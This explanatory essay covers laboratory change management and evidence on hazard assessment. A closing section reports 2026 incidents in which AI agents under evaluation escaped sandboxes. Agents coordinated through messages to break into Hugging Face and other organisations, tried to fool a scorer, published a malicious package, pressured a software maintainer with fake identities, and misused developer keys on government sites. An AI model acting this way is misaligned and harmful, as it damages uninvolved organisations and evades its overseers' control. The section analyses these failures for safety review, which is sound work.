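Industry has also had to consider staff changes, which aren't on the process safety rule's list of changes. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), by OSHA's enforcement director, addresses how the rule applies when a plant changes its organisation or staffing.

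A departing student may be the only person in a laboratory who knows why the group uses a particular control. The American Chemical Society warns that people who don't understand the reason for a control are unlikely to see that a change has made it inadequate. Writing the reason next to each control would help and would take only a few words.

### Approving an envelope of conditions

Laboratories can adapt the industrial approach by approving a range of conditions, called an envelope, instead of a single set. A workable procedure has five steps:

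1. Approve the envelope. Specify the permitted materials, maximum quantity, temperature range, equipment, location and people, along with the assumptions behind them.
2. Screen each change. Before making it, compare the whole experiment, as it would now run, with the envelope.
3. If it is inside, go ahead.
4. If it is outside, or nobody can tell, reassess the hazards and get approval from whoever has the authority.
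5. Record the change, the decision, the reason and who made it.

For example, the envelope might permit either of two solvents, up to 5 grams of product and temperatures from 20 to 50 °C. A student could then try 30 °C on Monday and 40 °C on Tuesday without asking anyone. Using a third solvent would require a new hazard assessment, even at 20 °C.

The envelope should cover only conditions that someone has assessed. If it is too wide, almost every change passes and the screening achieves nothing. People may eventually stop asking for permission if the envelope is so narrow that they have to ask constantly.

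### Screening questions from nuclear power

Numerical limits don't cover every change, so a laboratory also needs questions for judging the rest. US nuclear plants have a well-developed set, because their operators can't ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about every minor change. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, known as 10 CFR 50.59, allows an operator to make a change, or run a test that its safety report doesn't describe, without amending its licence. The licence's technical specifications must stay the same, and the answer to all eight questions below must be no. The laboratory versions are adaptations and are not part of the rule.

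| Would the change do this at a reactor? | Laboratory version |
|---|---|
| Make a known accident more than minimally more frequent | Is a hazard on our list now more likely? |
| Make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | Is a control, such as the stirrer, more likely to fail? |
| Make a known accident's consequences more than minimally worse | Could the accident injure someone more seriously? |
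| Make a malfunction's consequences more than minimally worse | Would a failed control do more damage? |
| Make a different type of accident possible | Could something happen that isn't on our list? |
| Make a malfunction with a different result possible | Could a control fail in a way we haven't considered? |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Does it exceed or move a limit such as the flask's pressure rating? |
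| Depart from the method of evaluation in the safety report | Did we rely on a test or calculation that no longer applies? |

The rule allows a minimal increase in a known risk but not a new type of accident. This is a good principle for laboratories too, since nobody has chosen controls for an accident that isn't in the assessment. But someone still has to think of the new accident, so the questions share the main weakness of what-if analysis.

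Operators must also write down why each change didn't need an amendment, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. A written reason is more useful than a ticked box because a later reader can check whether the reason still holds.

### Three harmless changes that add up

Comparing each change separately with the original experiment can miss the combined effect of several changes. In this invented example, a chemist adds an ingredient to a flask over one hour, and the ingredient reacts immediately. The flask stands in a bath at 20 °C, and the mixture settles at 30 °C, below the approved upper limit of 50 °C.

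The mixture's temperature above the bath depends on how fast the reaction produces heat and how easily the heat escapes:

Temperature above the bath = heat produced per minute ÷ (surface area × heat transferred per minute, per unit of area and per degree)

The group then makes three changes:

- A new solvent passes heat to the glass 20% less well, so the temperature above the bath goes up by a factor of 1.25.
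- A doubled batch, added over the same hour, produces twice as much heat per minute. A flask of the same shape has only about 1.59 times as much surface, so the factor is 1.26.
- A new student reads "add slowly" in the procedure and takes 30 minutes instead of an hour, so the factor is 2.

| Changes | Above the bath | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 °C | 30 °C |
| New solvent | 12.5 °C | 32.5 °C |
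| Doubled batch | 12.6 °C | 32.6 °C |
| New student | 20 °C | 40 °C |
| New solvent and doubled batch | 15.7 °C | 35.7 °C |
| New solvent and new student | 25 °C | 45 °C |
| Doubled batch and new student | 25.2 °C | 45.2 °C |
| All three | 31.5 °C | 51.5 °C |

A reviewer could approve each change separately, or any two together, without seeing a problem, because only a calculation that includes all three shows that the experiment exceeds the limit. The new solvent might also lower the limit, for instance if it boiled at 45 °C.

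A stop point at 50 °C would catch the mistake, but only once the flask was hot. It would be better to include the addition time in the envelope. If the procedure said "take at least an hour" instead of "slowly", the student's 30 minutes would be outside the envelope from the start.

### How small changes become a large one

Changes can also accumulate over months. If a group increases its batch by 20% at a time, no single step looks alarming, but 13 steps make the batch more than ten times as large. The American Chemical Society warns that a mistaken view of a risk grows stronger when people keep relying on a control without challenging it.

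Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a similar problem and proposed treating an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory guideline. In a 1999 letter, an NRC advisory committee replied that the 10% figure was not sufficiently justified, although both the staff and industry accepted it. Seven changes that each used up 10% of the remaining gap would all count as minimal, but together they would use up more than half of the original gap.

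A laboratory can limit drift by comparing each changed experiment with the version that reviewers last assessed in full, not the previous week's. It can also set an expiry date for the approval or a maximum number of changes, after which someone repeats the assessment. The process safety rule requires plants to update their hazard analyses at least every five years, which is much too long for a research group whose members may all have left by then.

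### Does logging every change stop research?

Scientists can reasonably object that they would never finish an experiment if they had to fill in a form for every adjustment. The strictest advice, H2tools' *Management of Change* for hydrogen laboratories, calls for a documented review of even minor changes by the operator, the supervisor and at least one outside expert. If each review took three people ten minutes, a group that made ten changes a week would spend five hours of staff time on them, and finding the outside expert could take longer.

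Requiring changes to be reviewed and documented may be worthwhile for experiments with hydrogen, which ignites easily. H2tools says that unreviewed or undocumented changes have caused too many incidents, some of them disastrous. But the same rule would be excessive for a chemist who adjusts the temperature of a few milligrams of a well-understood mixture.

An envelope removes most of the objection because changes inside it need no approval. Researchers already record their conditions in a notebook, so logging a change may take only one more line. The American Chemical Society also recommends making revisions easy, which is sensible because people are more likely to avoid a slow process.

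Some universities have written procedures for managing changes like those used in industry. At the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, departmental coordinators help run the programme and arrange training, while the safety director oversees it and checks inventory and purchases for changes. Purchase records could reveal a new chemical that a researcher forgot to mention, but not a bottle that has been on the shelf too long. A written procedure doesn't show how often researchers follow it or whether accidents become rarer.

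### When software chooses the next experiment

In an automated or "self-driving" laboratory, software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. The changes can come too fast for a person to screen each one, so people have to program the approved limits in advance.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, treats each limit as a condition that the software can calculate. For a maximum of 60 °C, the safety margin is 60 minus the current temperature, and it must never fall below zero. The controller also restricts how quickly the margin can shrink:

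Heating rate ≤ k × (60 − current temperature)

If k is 0.1 per minute, the mixture may warm at up to 2 °C per minute at 40 °C, but at only 0.5 °C per minute at 55 °C. The controller changes the software's command only as much as needed to follow this rule. This works only while the equipment can still control the temperature, which it can't do during a runaway reaction.

Before running a step, the system simulates it and checks the whole path to the result, because a mixture could start and finish at safe temperatures but overheat in between. The framework also calls for human oversight when work approaches the boundary or involves something new.

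Coded limits can cover more than temperature. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes limits on container volume and stirring speed, and rules that reject hazardous combinations of chemicals before a run starts. But someone has to know a combination is dangerous to write a rule against it, so the rules could miss a hazard in a new reaction.

Equipment may also give the software too little information. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) notes that a centrifuge's usual software connection doesn't show whether the rotor is sealed or what is in it. A command to open the lid could be correct as code and still expose someone to a pathogen.

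In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested coded limits on a real instrument. Chemists had prepared 28 small reactions to find the best way to make a dye. An AI agent used a language model to choose the order in which to analyse the samples. A researcher approved the instrument method, sample volume, permitted samples and number of injections, then separately switched on the agent's access to the instrument.

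The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and software checks refused or deferred 12 requests. One came before the researcher had switched on access, and the others were duplicates or came when an instrument was in use or the queue was full. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded the injection limit, so the trial provides little evidence of how the checks would handle a serious attempt to go beyond what was approved. Liu and colleagues also didn't test the emergency stop during the physical experiment. They acknowledge that the checks don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous, and suggest adding such an assessment before anyone approves the limits. Replacing the agent's language model would be another change to screen.

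The only change to the approved limits came about 20 minutes after approval, when the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new limit was entered directly into the database without formal approval. The agent then used 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. More injections of prepared samples probably posed little danger, but the same shortcut could have been used to raise a temperature limit.

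## Does formal hazard assessment reduce laboratory incidents?

Institutions ask researchers to spend time on hazard assessment because they expect it to prevent accidents. Testing whether it does would require incident counts and hours of hazardous work from before and after laboratories began formal assessments, along with the same figures from similar laboratories that had changed nothing.

The comparison laboratories are needed because injury rates change for many reasons besides hazard assessment. The University of Oregon's *2024 injury and incident summary* shows that recorded injuries fell from 2.11 per 100 full-time workers in 2019 to 0.81 in 2020, probably because the pandemic kept most people off campus. The rate for the university's industry also fell that year, from 1.60 to 1.20, and by 2024 the university's rate had risen to 1.71. If the university had introduced a new assessment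 form in January 2020, the form would have appeared to cut the injury rate by 62%. These figures cover the whole university, so they don't show what happened in its laboratories.

### What researchers had measured by 2020

When the chemist John Trant became co-lead of his department's safety committee at the University of Windsor in Canada, he looked for training and other measures that had been shown to reduce accidents. He found very little, according to University Affairs' *Paper raises concerns about the lack of research on academic lab safety*. He then reviewed the research with Dana Ménard, a clinical psychologist.

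Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, could not find an annual count of accidents in academic laboratories. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had listed 120 accidents since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths, but this included only accidents severe enough that universities had to report them. The only proper study of several institutions covered 574 accidents in Colorado between 1966 and 1984. About 81% happened in teaching laboratories, and many involved techniques that chemists have since abandoned, such as pipetting by mouth.

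Studies of safety programmes had other weaknesses. They rarely had a control group, often tested several measures at once, and generally didn't count accidents. They usually took place at a single institution, where the people who had set up the programme also evaluated it. One study of training sessions found that students reported better knowledge and attitudes but did not behave any more safely. Many studies measure only attitudes, so they may not show whether a programme improved behaviour, and Ménard and Trant found no research on whether people with better attitudes work more safely.

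No study since then appears to have compared incident rates in laboratories with and without formal hazard assessment.

### Incident records from Canada, Korea and Iowa

*Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* reports the number of exposure incidents per 100 active laboratory licences from 2016 to 2022. The rate fell over the period to a low of 3.7 in 2022. A rate is more useful than a count, but the number of licences doesn't show how many hours people worked, and there is no comparison group. Incident reports also cited standard operating procedures less often as a root cause, and human factors more often. Procedures may have improved, or investigators may have started to classify causes differently.

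*Fire Safety Knowledge of Firefighting Equipment among Local and Foreign University Students* reports that Korea had 140 laboratory accidents in 2018, 87 of them (62%) in universities. That share alone doesn't show that universities have a higher accident rate, because their rate would be the same as that of other laboratories if they also did 62% of the country's laboratory work.

The most detailed records come from Iowa State University. *Analysis of injury data to improve safety and training* (Simmons, Matos and Simpson, 2017) reports 1,497 laboratory incidents there between 2001 and 2014, an average of 1.24 a year per 100 full-time-equivalent employees. The rate fell over the period, but the study wasn't designed to show why.

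Simmons and colleagues also show that incident statistics depend heavily on how people fill in forms. Students made up 12% of the recorded laboratory incidents in one year and almost 48% in another, partly because the university had earlier recorded some students as "hourly workers". When they read the descriptions of injuries from 2007 onwards, they found 208 that animals had caused. The original forms had classed only 109 of these as animal injuries and the rest as bruises, sprains and so on.

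After this correction, animals accounted for 26.1% of the incidents, cuts for 23.3% and chemicals for 9.2%. A programme that halved chemical injuries would have lowered the total by less than 5%, too small a change to notice among normal yearly variation. Evaluators should count the kinds of incident that the assessment could have prevented, and should choose those kinds before they see the results.

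### The claim that academic laboratories are 10 to 50 times as dangerous

Advocates of industrial methods cite the statistic that academic laboratories have 10 to 50 times the accident rate of industrial ones. It appears in the 1995 edition of the *CRC Handbook of Laboratory Safety*, which supports it only with the words "it has been estimated".

In *Source of the OSHA statement* (2016), Backus and other members of a safety mailing list traced the estimate to James Kaufman of the Laboratory Safety Institute. When one member asked him about it in 2003, Kaufman thought the handbook's editor was probably referring to him and said the true figure was still about 10 to 100. He told Backus, who managed safety at Washington University in St. Louis, that he had surveyed a few chemistry departments in the 1980s. Another member had heard that Kaufman said the number had no basis. These second-hand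 accounts don't quite agree, and none describes data that could support the range.

A more precise version of the claim is that researchers are 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory. Three chemical company executives published this figure in a 2013 letter and attributed it to OSHA statistics. Kemsley (2016), in *Source of the OSHA statement*, explains that the executives had compared the injury rate for whole universities, including dining halls and groundskeeping, with the overall rate at one company, Dow. The magazine that printed the letter added a correction in August 2016, which Chemjobber (2016) reproduces in *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates*. Yet *Implementation of Chemical Health, Safety, and Environmental Risk Assessment in Laboratories* still presents the figure as the result of an OSHA survey.

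The Iowa State records allow a rough test. US companies in scientific research and development had 1.2 recordable incidents per 100 full-time employees in 2009, according to Ceramic Industry's *How Does Academic Lab Safety Impact Your Workplace?*. Ten times that rate would be 12 per 100, and fifty times would be 60.

Iowa State averaged 107 laboratory incidents a year. A rate of 60 per 100 would mean it had only about 180 full-time laboratory workers, or 360 if people reported just half of the incidents. That is hard to believe for a university with 6,000 faculty and staff and about 5,000 graduate students. A rate of 12 per 100 would mean about 890, which is harder to rule out. The comparison isn't exact, since Iowa State's count probably includes injuries too minor to be recordable, and the companies' rate includes office staff.

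Robin Izzo, who directed safety at Princeton, wrote in the same discussion that several universities had compared their rates with those of companies known for safety and found no significant difference. She and Backus both ran university safety offices, so they weren't neutral. Academic laboratories may well be more dangerous than industrial ones, but nobody has shown by how much. Federal statistics can't show the difference because they leave out unpaid students. A University of Texas safety manager pointed out in an exchange with Tung (2015), in *Laboratory Injury Rate Reference*, that they also don't separate industrial laboratories from the rest of a company.

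### How many researchers assess risk at all

Formal assessment can't prevent many accidents if few people do it. In 2012 the University of California, Los Angeles, commissioned an international survey that about 2,400 scientists answered. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reports that almost two-thirds of the British scientists used their organisation's approved form for risk assessments, which the national regulator requires. Among the Americans, only a quarter used their organisation's form, and more than half said they assessed risk "informally".

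Schröder and colleagues, apparently using the same survey, compared American researchers in different sectors. Ménard and Trant report that 18% of academic researchers assessed risk, against 43% in industry and 36% in government. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* says the first two figures are the shares who used "risk assessment methods" before experiments. If more than half of American scientists assess risk informally, 18% is probably the share of academics who assess it formally. The gap between universities and industry may be real, but the 18% figure doesn't mean the other academics ignore risk.

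In a smaller Canadian survey by Ayi and Hon, 27% of the 56 respondents (about 15 people) said they never assessed risk. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could have been between about 17% and 40%.

The most encouraging figure comes from Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories*. About 70% of their academic respondents used a standard safety review for new or modified equipment. But only 26 of the roughly 150 principal investigators who were sent the survey completed it. If none of the others used such a review, the true share would be about 12%, and if all of them did, about 95%. Ezenwa and colleagues acknowledge that safety-conscious people may have been more likely to reply.

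Supervisors may also not know what happens in their own laboratories. In the 2012 survey, 40% of junior scientists said that people worked alone in their laboratory every day, but only 26% of senior scientists said so. The survey's sample wasn't random either, because the organisers emailed people registered on the journal *Nature*'s website and asked research leaders to pass the survey on. All of these studies rely on self-reports, and most people know they are supposed to assess risk.

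### When better reporting hides an improvement

Ménard and Trant report that 25% to 38% of laboratory personnel had been involved in an accident or injury that they didn't report to their supervisor. They cite three sources for this range: Simmons and colleagues, who took their figure of 25.9% from the 2012 survey; a study of undergraduates in chemistry courses; and a study of job insecurity and accident reporting in two countries. The range is therefore a poor guide to how much goes unreported in research laboratories.

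The 25% figure is also a share of people, not incidents. Someone who left one of ten injuries unreported counts the same as someone who left all ten unreported, so the share of incidents that go unreported could be much higher or lower.

Underreporting makes safety programmes hard to evaluate, because a good programme encourages people to report. Suppose a university has 100 incidents a year, of which 40 are reported. It then introduces hazard assessments, which prevent 30% of incidents, and persuades people to report more of the rest. The number of reports could rise even though fewer incidents occur.

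| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 70 |
| Share reported | 40% | 80% |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 56 |

Reports rise by 40% although people are having fewer accidents. An administrator who saw only the last row might cancel the programme.

Changes in reporting can be much larger than this. Simmons and colleagues describe how the anaesthesia department at a children's hospital in Denver introduced a system for reporting near misses. Reports rose from 4 to 150 over three months, which is not evidence that anaesthesia had become almost 40 times as dangerous. Reports can also fall without any improvement in safety, because people may report fewer accidents if their laboratory punishes them for accidents.

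Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by counting events that are hard to hide, such as fires and injuries that need hospital treatment. They can also run anonymous surveys to estimate how reporting has changed. But serious events are rare, so any effect on them is hard to detect.

### Why a trial would have to be enormous

Suppose serious incidents occur once per 100 laboratory-years, so that a group of 100 laboratories has about one a year. Researchers want to know whether formal assessment halves that rate. They assign laboratories at random to two equal groups, one of which does formal assessments. They want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and only a 5% chance of seeing a difference if there is none. The standard approximation for rare events is:

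Laboratory-years per group = 7.85 × (first rate + second rate) ÷ (first rate − second rate)²

If serious incidents occur at rates of 0.01 per laboratory-year in one group and 0.005 in the other, a study needs 7.85 × 0.015 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 laboratory-years in each group, to detect the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The factor 7.85 comes from those two percentages. Researchers would expect about 47 serious incidents in the first group and 24 in the second.

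| Incidents per laboratory-year without the programme | To detect a halving | To detect a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (serious incidents) | 4,700 per group | 35,300 per group |
| 0.1 (for example, minor injuries) | 470 per group | 3,500 per group |
| 1 (for example, near misses) | 47 per group | 350 per group |

Ménard and Trant counted about 880 research groups in Canada's chemistry departments and expected around 10,000 in the United States. A trial that measured serious incidents would therefore need nearly every American group for a year, or every Canadian group for almost 11 years. In practice it would have to be even larger, because laboratories in the same department share training and equipment. Researchers would probably have to randomise whole departments, so each laboratory would provide less information.

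A trial that one university could afford might give a misleading result. Suppose the programme halved the rate of serious incidents. With 100 laboratories in each group for five years, researchers would expect five serious incidents in the group without the programme and 2.5 in the group with it. There would still be a 23% chance that the group with the programme had at least as many serious incidents as the other group.

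A study that counts near misses would need far fewer laboratories, but near misses are the events that people can most easily leave unreported. Researchers would have to measure them in a way that didn't depend on the programme, such as by sending observers to both groups.

### Evidence from companies, inspections and hospitals

Successes reported by companies are hard to interpret. Simmons and colleagues mention that OSHA-reportable incidents at the firm PIKA International fell from four to one in the year after it began recording near misses. If the true rate hadn't changed and people worked the same hours, there would still be about a 19% chance of five incidents splitting at least this favourably between the two years. Firms with disappointing results also have less reason to publicise them.

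Although OSHA's process safety rule covers many chemical plants, its effect on accidents is hard to measure. It applies across the country, so there is no similar group of large plants without it. Sites below its thresholds are a poor comparison because they hold smaller amounts of dangerous material. A fall in accidents after the rule could also have come from better equipment or from companies closing old plants.

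Inspection results are easier to collect than accident rates, and in the 2012 survey two-thirds of scientists thought inspections improved safety. Passing an inspection is useful evidence of safety only if laboratories that pass have fewer accidents. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* describes a university where an inspector had audited 118 chemical laboratories before an explosion. A count of completed inspections would not have shown that principal investigators left many of the problems uncorrected, or that the inspection had not confirmed the use of gas storage tanks.

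Surgery offers better evidence about checklists because hospitals record deaths reliably and perform many similar operations. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results at eight hospitals in different countries before and after they introduced a 19-item WHO checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

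Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The result is compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but it makes a near-halving very unlikely in Ontario.

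Both studies compared results before and after the checklist without a control group, so other changes could have affected the results of either. The eight hospitals had joined a research project and received help introducing the checklist, while most of Ontario's adopted it under a provincial policy. Staff who have to complete a form may tick the boxes without having the conversation it is meant to start. The eight hospitals also began with a higher death rate, so they had more room to improve.

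I think the Ontario result is the better guide to what a university should expect if it simply makes a form compulsory. Even the good result from the eight hospitals applies only partly to research, because surgeons knew which steps people tended to forget.

### Finding hazards, changing behaviour and preventing injuries

The most plausible of the three claims usually made for formal assessment is that it helps laboratory teams find more hazards. The American Chemical Society's worked examples illustrate this, but there seems to be no controlled comparison of teams that use a formal method with teams that don't.

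Such a comparison would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could plant one known hazard in each of a set of experimental plans and measure how often reviewers found it. If reviewers found 50% of the hazards using informal review and 70% using structured review, about 90 plans in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

Evidence that assessment changes behaviour is mixed. The British figures suggest that more people fill in a form when the law requires it. Some training also changes behaviour. Simmons and colleagues describe an undergraduate class at Butler University in which the use of protective equipment rose to 100% after a fluorescent dye showed students how contamination had spread to their hands. But this was a demonstration in a teaching laboratory, not a hazard assessment. The training study that Ménard and Trant describe found no change in behaviour.

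There is no good direct evidence that formal hazard assessment reduces injuries, or that it doesn't. The lack of a measured effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't work, because a programme could halve serious incidents at a large university without anyone being able to tell.

Institutions still have to decide how much assessment to require. Suppose it takes each laboratory 20 hours a year, and serious incidents again occur once per 100 laboratory-years. If assessment halves them, preventing one takes 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. If assessment prevents only a tenth of them, it takes 20,000 hours to prevent one. Most institutions would accept 4,000 hours, but many would hesitate at 20,000. If a fifth of the assessment time went on experiments that carried nearly all the serious risk, assessing only those would cut either figure by almost 80%.

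## Machine learning tests and training runs that reached outside systems

Companies that develop AI models also run experiments with no tested procedure. In 2026, several of these experiments reached the computers of uninvolved organisations, and the people who ran the experiments published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

In a training run, a developer adjusts a model so that it does better at a large set of tasks. In reinforcement learning (RL), a common form of training, the model attempts each task and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. An evaluation tests what a model can do without changing it. In both training and evaluation, the model often works as an AI agent, which uses tools to take actions such as running code. Developers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep those actions away from the internet and the developer's other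 systems.

A familiar test becomes a new experiment when a developer gives it to a new model, because the test is meant to discover how that model behaves. Tests of hacking ability carry an extra risk because developers switch off the safeguards that normally block dangerous actions, so that they can measure the model's own ability. With those safeguards off, the sandbox has to provide most of the protection.

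### OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI planned for each agent to work alone and offline on one of the 898 tasks in a test called ExploitGym. The agents could install software only through a shared internal service.

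That service was the weak point, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents used it to leave messages for one another, and previously unknown flaws in it gave them access to the internet. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. No model has solved 198 of them, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

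Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with the research organisation Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer,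 although as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an internal team sees signs of both the messages and the access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, but on-call responders advise that nobody needs to stop it |
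| 5 July | The shared service has failed, and responders find that agents had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations after fixing the flaws it knows about |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach without knowing who caused it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach and stop the evaluation |

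OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The attack had wound down by then because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model.

### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

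OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. In test environments built by an outside firm, Irregular, the models had to break into a fictional organisation's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

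Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had got into the systems of a real organisation:

- In four runs, Claude attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data.
- In one, Claude published a malicious software package. It was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.
- In one, a research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

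The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything either. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

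The search had also missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, from various points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

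### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents internet access deliberately, not through a faulty sandbox, so that they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). To compare two simulated networks, AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off.

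The assumption about how the agents would use the connection was wrong. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

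The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July a general security alert flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on a person being alert.

### OpenAI's September training run

OpenAI had already strengthened its controls when a research model in training briefly gained limited internet access in September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* attributes this to a configuration error. It dates the incident to 2 September, but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. NDTV's date is therefore probably a misprint. OpenAI contained the incident, and neither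 report mentions harm to any outside organisation.

Condon (2026) gives a different context for the pause in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found keys meant for developers and used them to collect public data from the Department of Education. In another, they took public information from the financial regulator's site and posted it elsewhere. Both accounts may be right if OpenAI stopped some work on 20 September and announced a wider pause five days later.

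### What a reviewer could have foreseen

Warning signs are easy to find once everyone knows how an experiment ended. It is fairer to ask whether a reviewer could have raised the hazard using what people knew before the work started or restarted.

| Case | What a checklist could have caught | What people already knew | What was harder to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Impossible tasks, and one set of credentials shared by many agents | By 7 July, that agents had used the shared service to communicate and had taken control of it | Hundreds of agents organising a joint attack |
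| Anthropic | The open connection | That the test depended on being offline | Models continuing despite signs that their targets were real |
| AISI | Misconfigured tasks, and no stated limits on online activity | That the internet was open, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company | An agent using fake identities to deceive a maintainer |
| OpenAI, September | The configuration error | That agents had escaped in July | Which setting would be wrong |

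Anthropic's open internet connection was the easiest hazard to catch. Testing whether a machine inside the environment could reach the internet would have given the same result in every affected run. Waiting for a model to misuse the connection would have been a very poor test, since only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in.

AISI's test plan included the hazard, because it gave agents internet access to download tools. A reviewer using what-if analysis could have asked what would happen if an agent used that access for anything else. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. This was a failure to manage a change, because using a more capable model changes the experiment even when the rest of the test stays the same. The unauthorised actions began four days after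 OpenAI's public disclosure, which had given anyone running a similar test good reason to review it.

A small pilot would probably have helped AISI as well. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) included unauthorised actions. At that rate, ten pilot runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one such run, although someone would have had to read the transcripts to notice it. The true chance may have been lower, because some agents reused accounts and material that earlier agents had left behind.

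What a reviewer could have foreseen in OpenAI's July case depends on the date. In April, a security reviewer could have asked what would happen if the shared service failed to keep agents apart, but would probably not have predicted that hundreds of agents would work together. One of METR's investigators titled her essay on the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. By 7 July, responders had seen agents communicating and taking control of the service, so the danger no longer had to be predicted. OpenAI restarted the tests after fixing the particular flaws the agents had used.

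OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Axios' description is more accurate, at least for the alert on 27 June, because staff traced the activity to its source at the time and still let the evaluation run. The leaders in charge of incident response also didn't understand the significance of the messages in early July. The Texas Tech groups had made a similar mistake when they divided up a dangerous 30-gram batch without asking why a student had been able to make it.

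The September error shows that a checklist has to include the right setting and that someone has to use it again after each change. OpenAI warned in its report on the July incident that security gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

Reviewers can limit the harm an agent can do without predicting its behaviour. Anthropic believes that, whatever was wrong with the models, none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But OpenAI had intended its July sandboxes to be closed, and agents still got out. For a highly capable model, reviewers also have to assume that the sandbox may fail, and decide who will watch for this and what will make them stop the run.

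### Pauses and conditions for restarting

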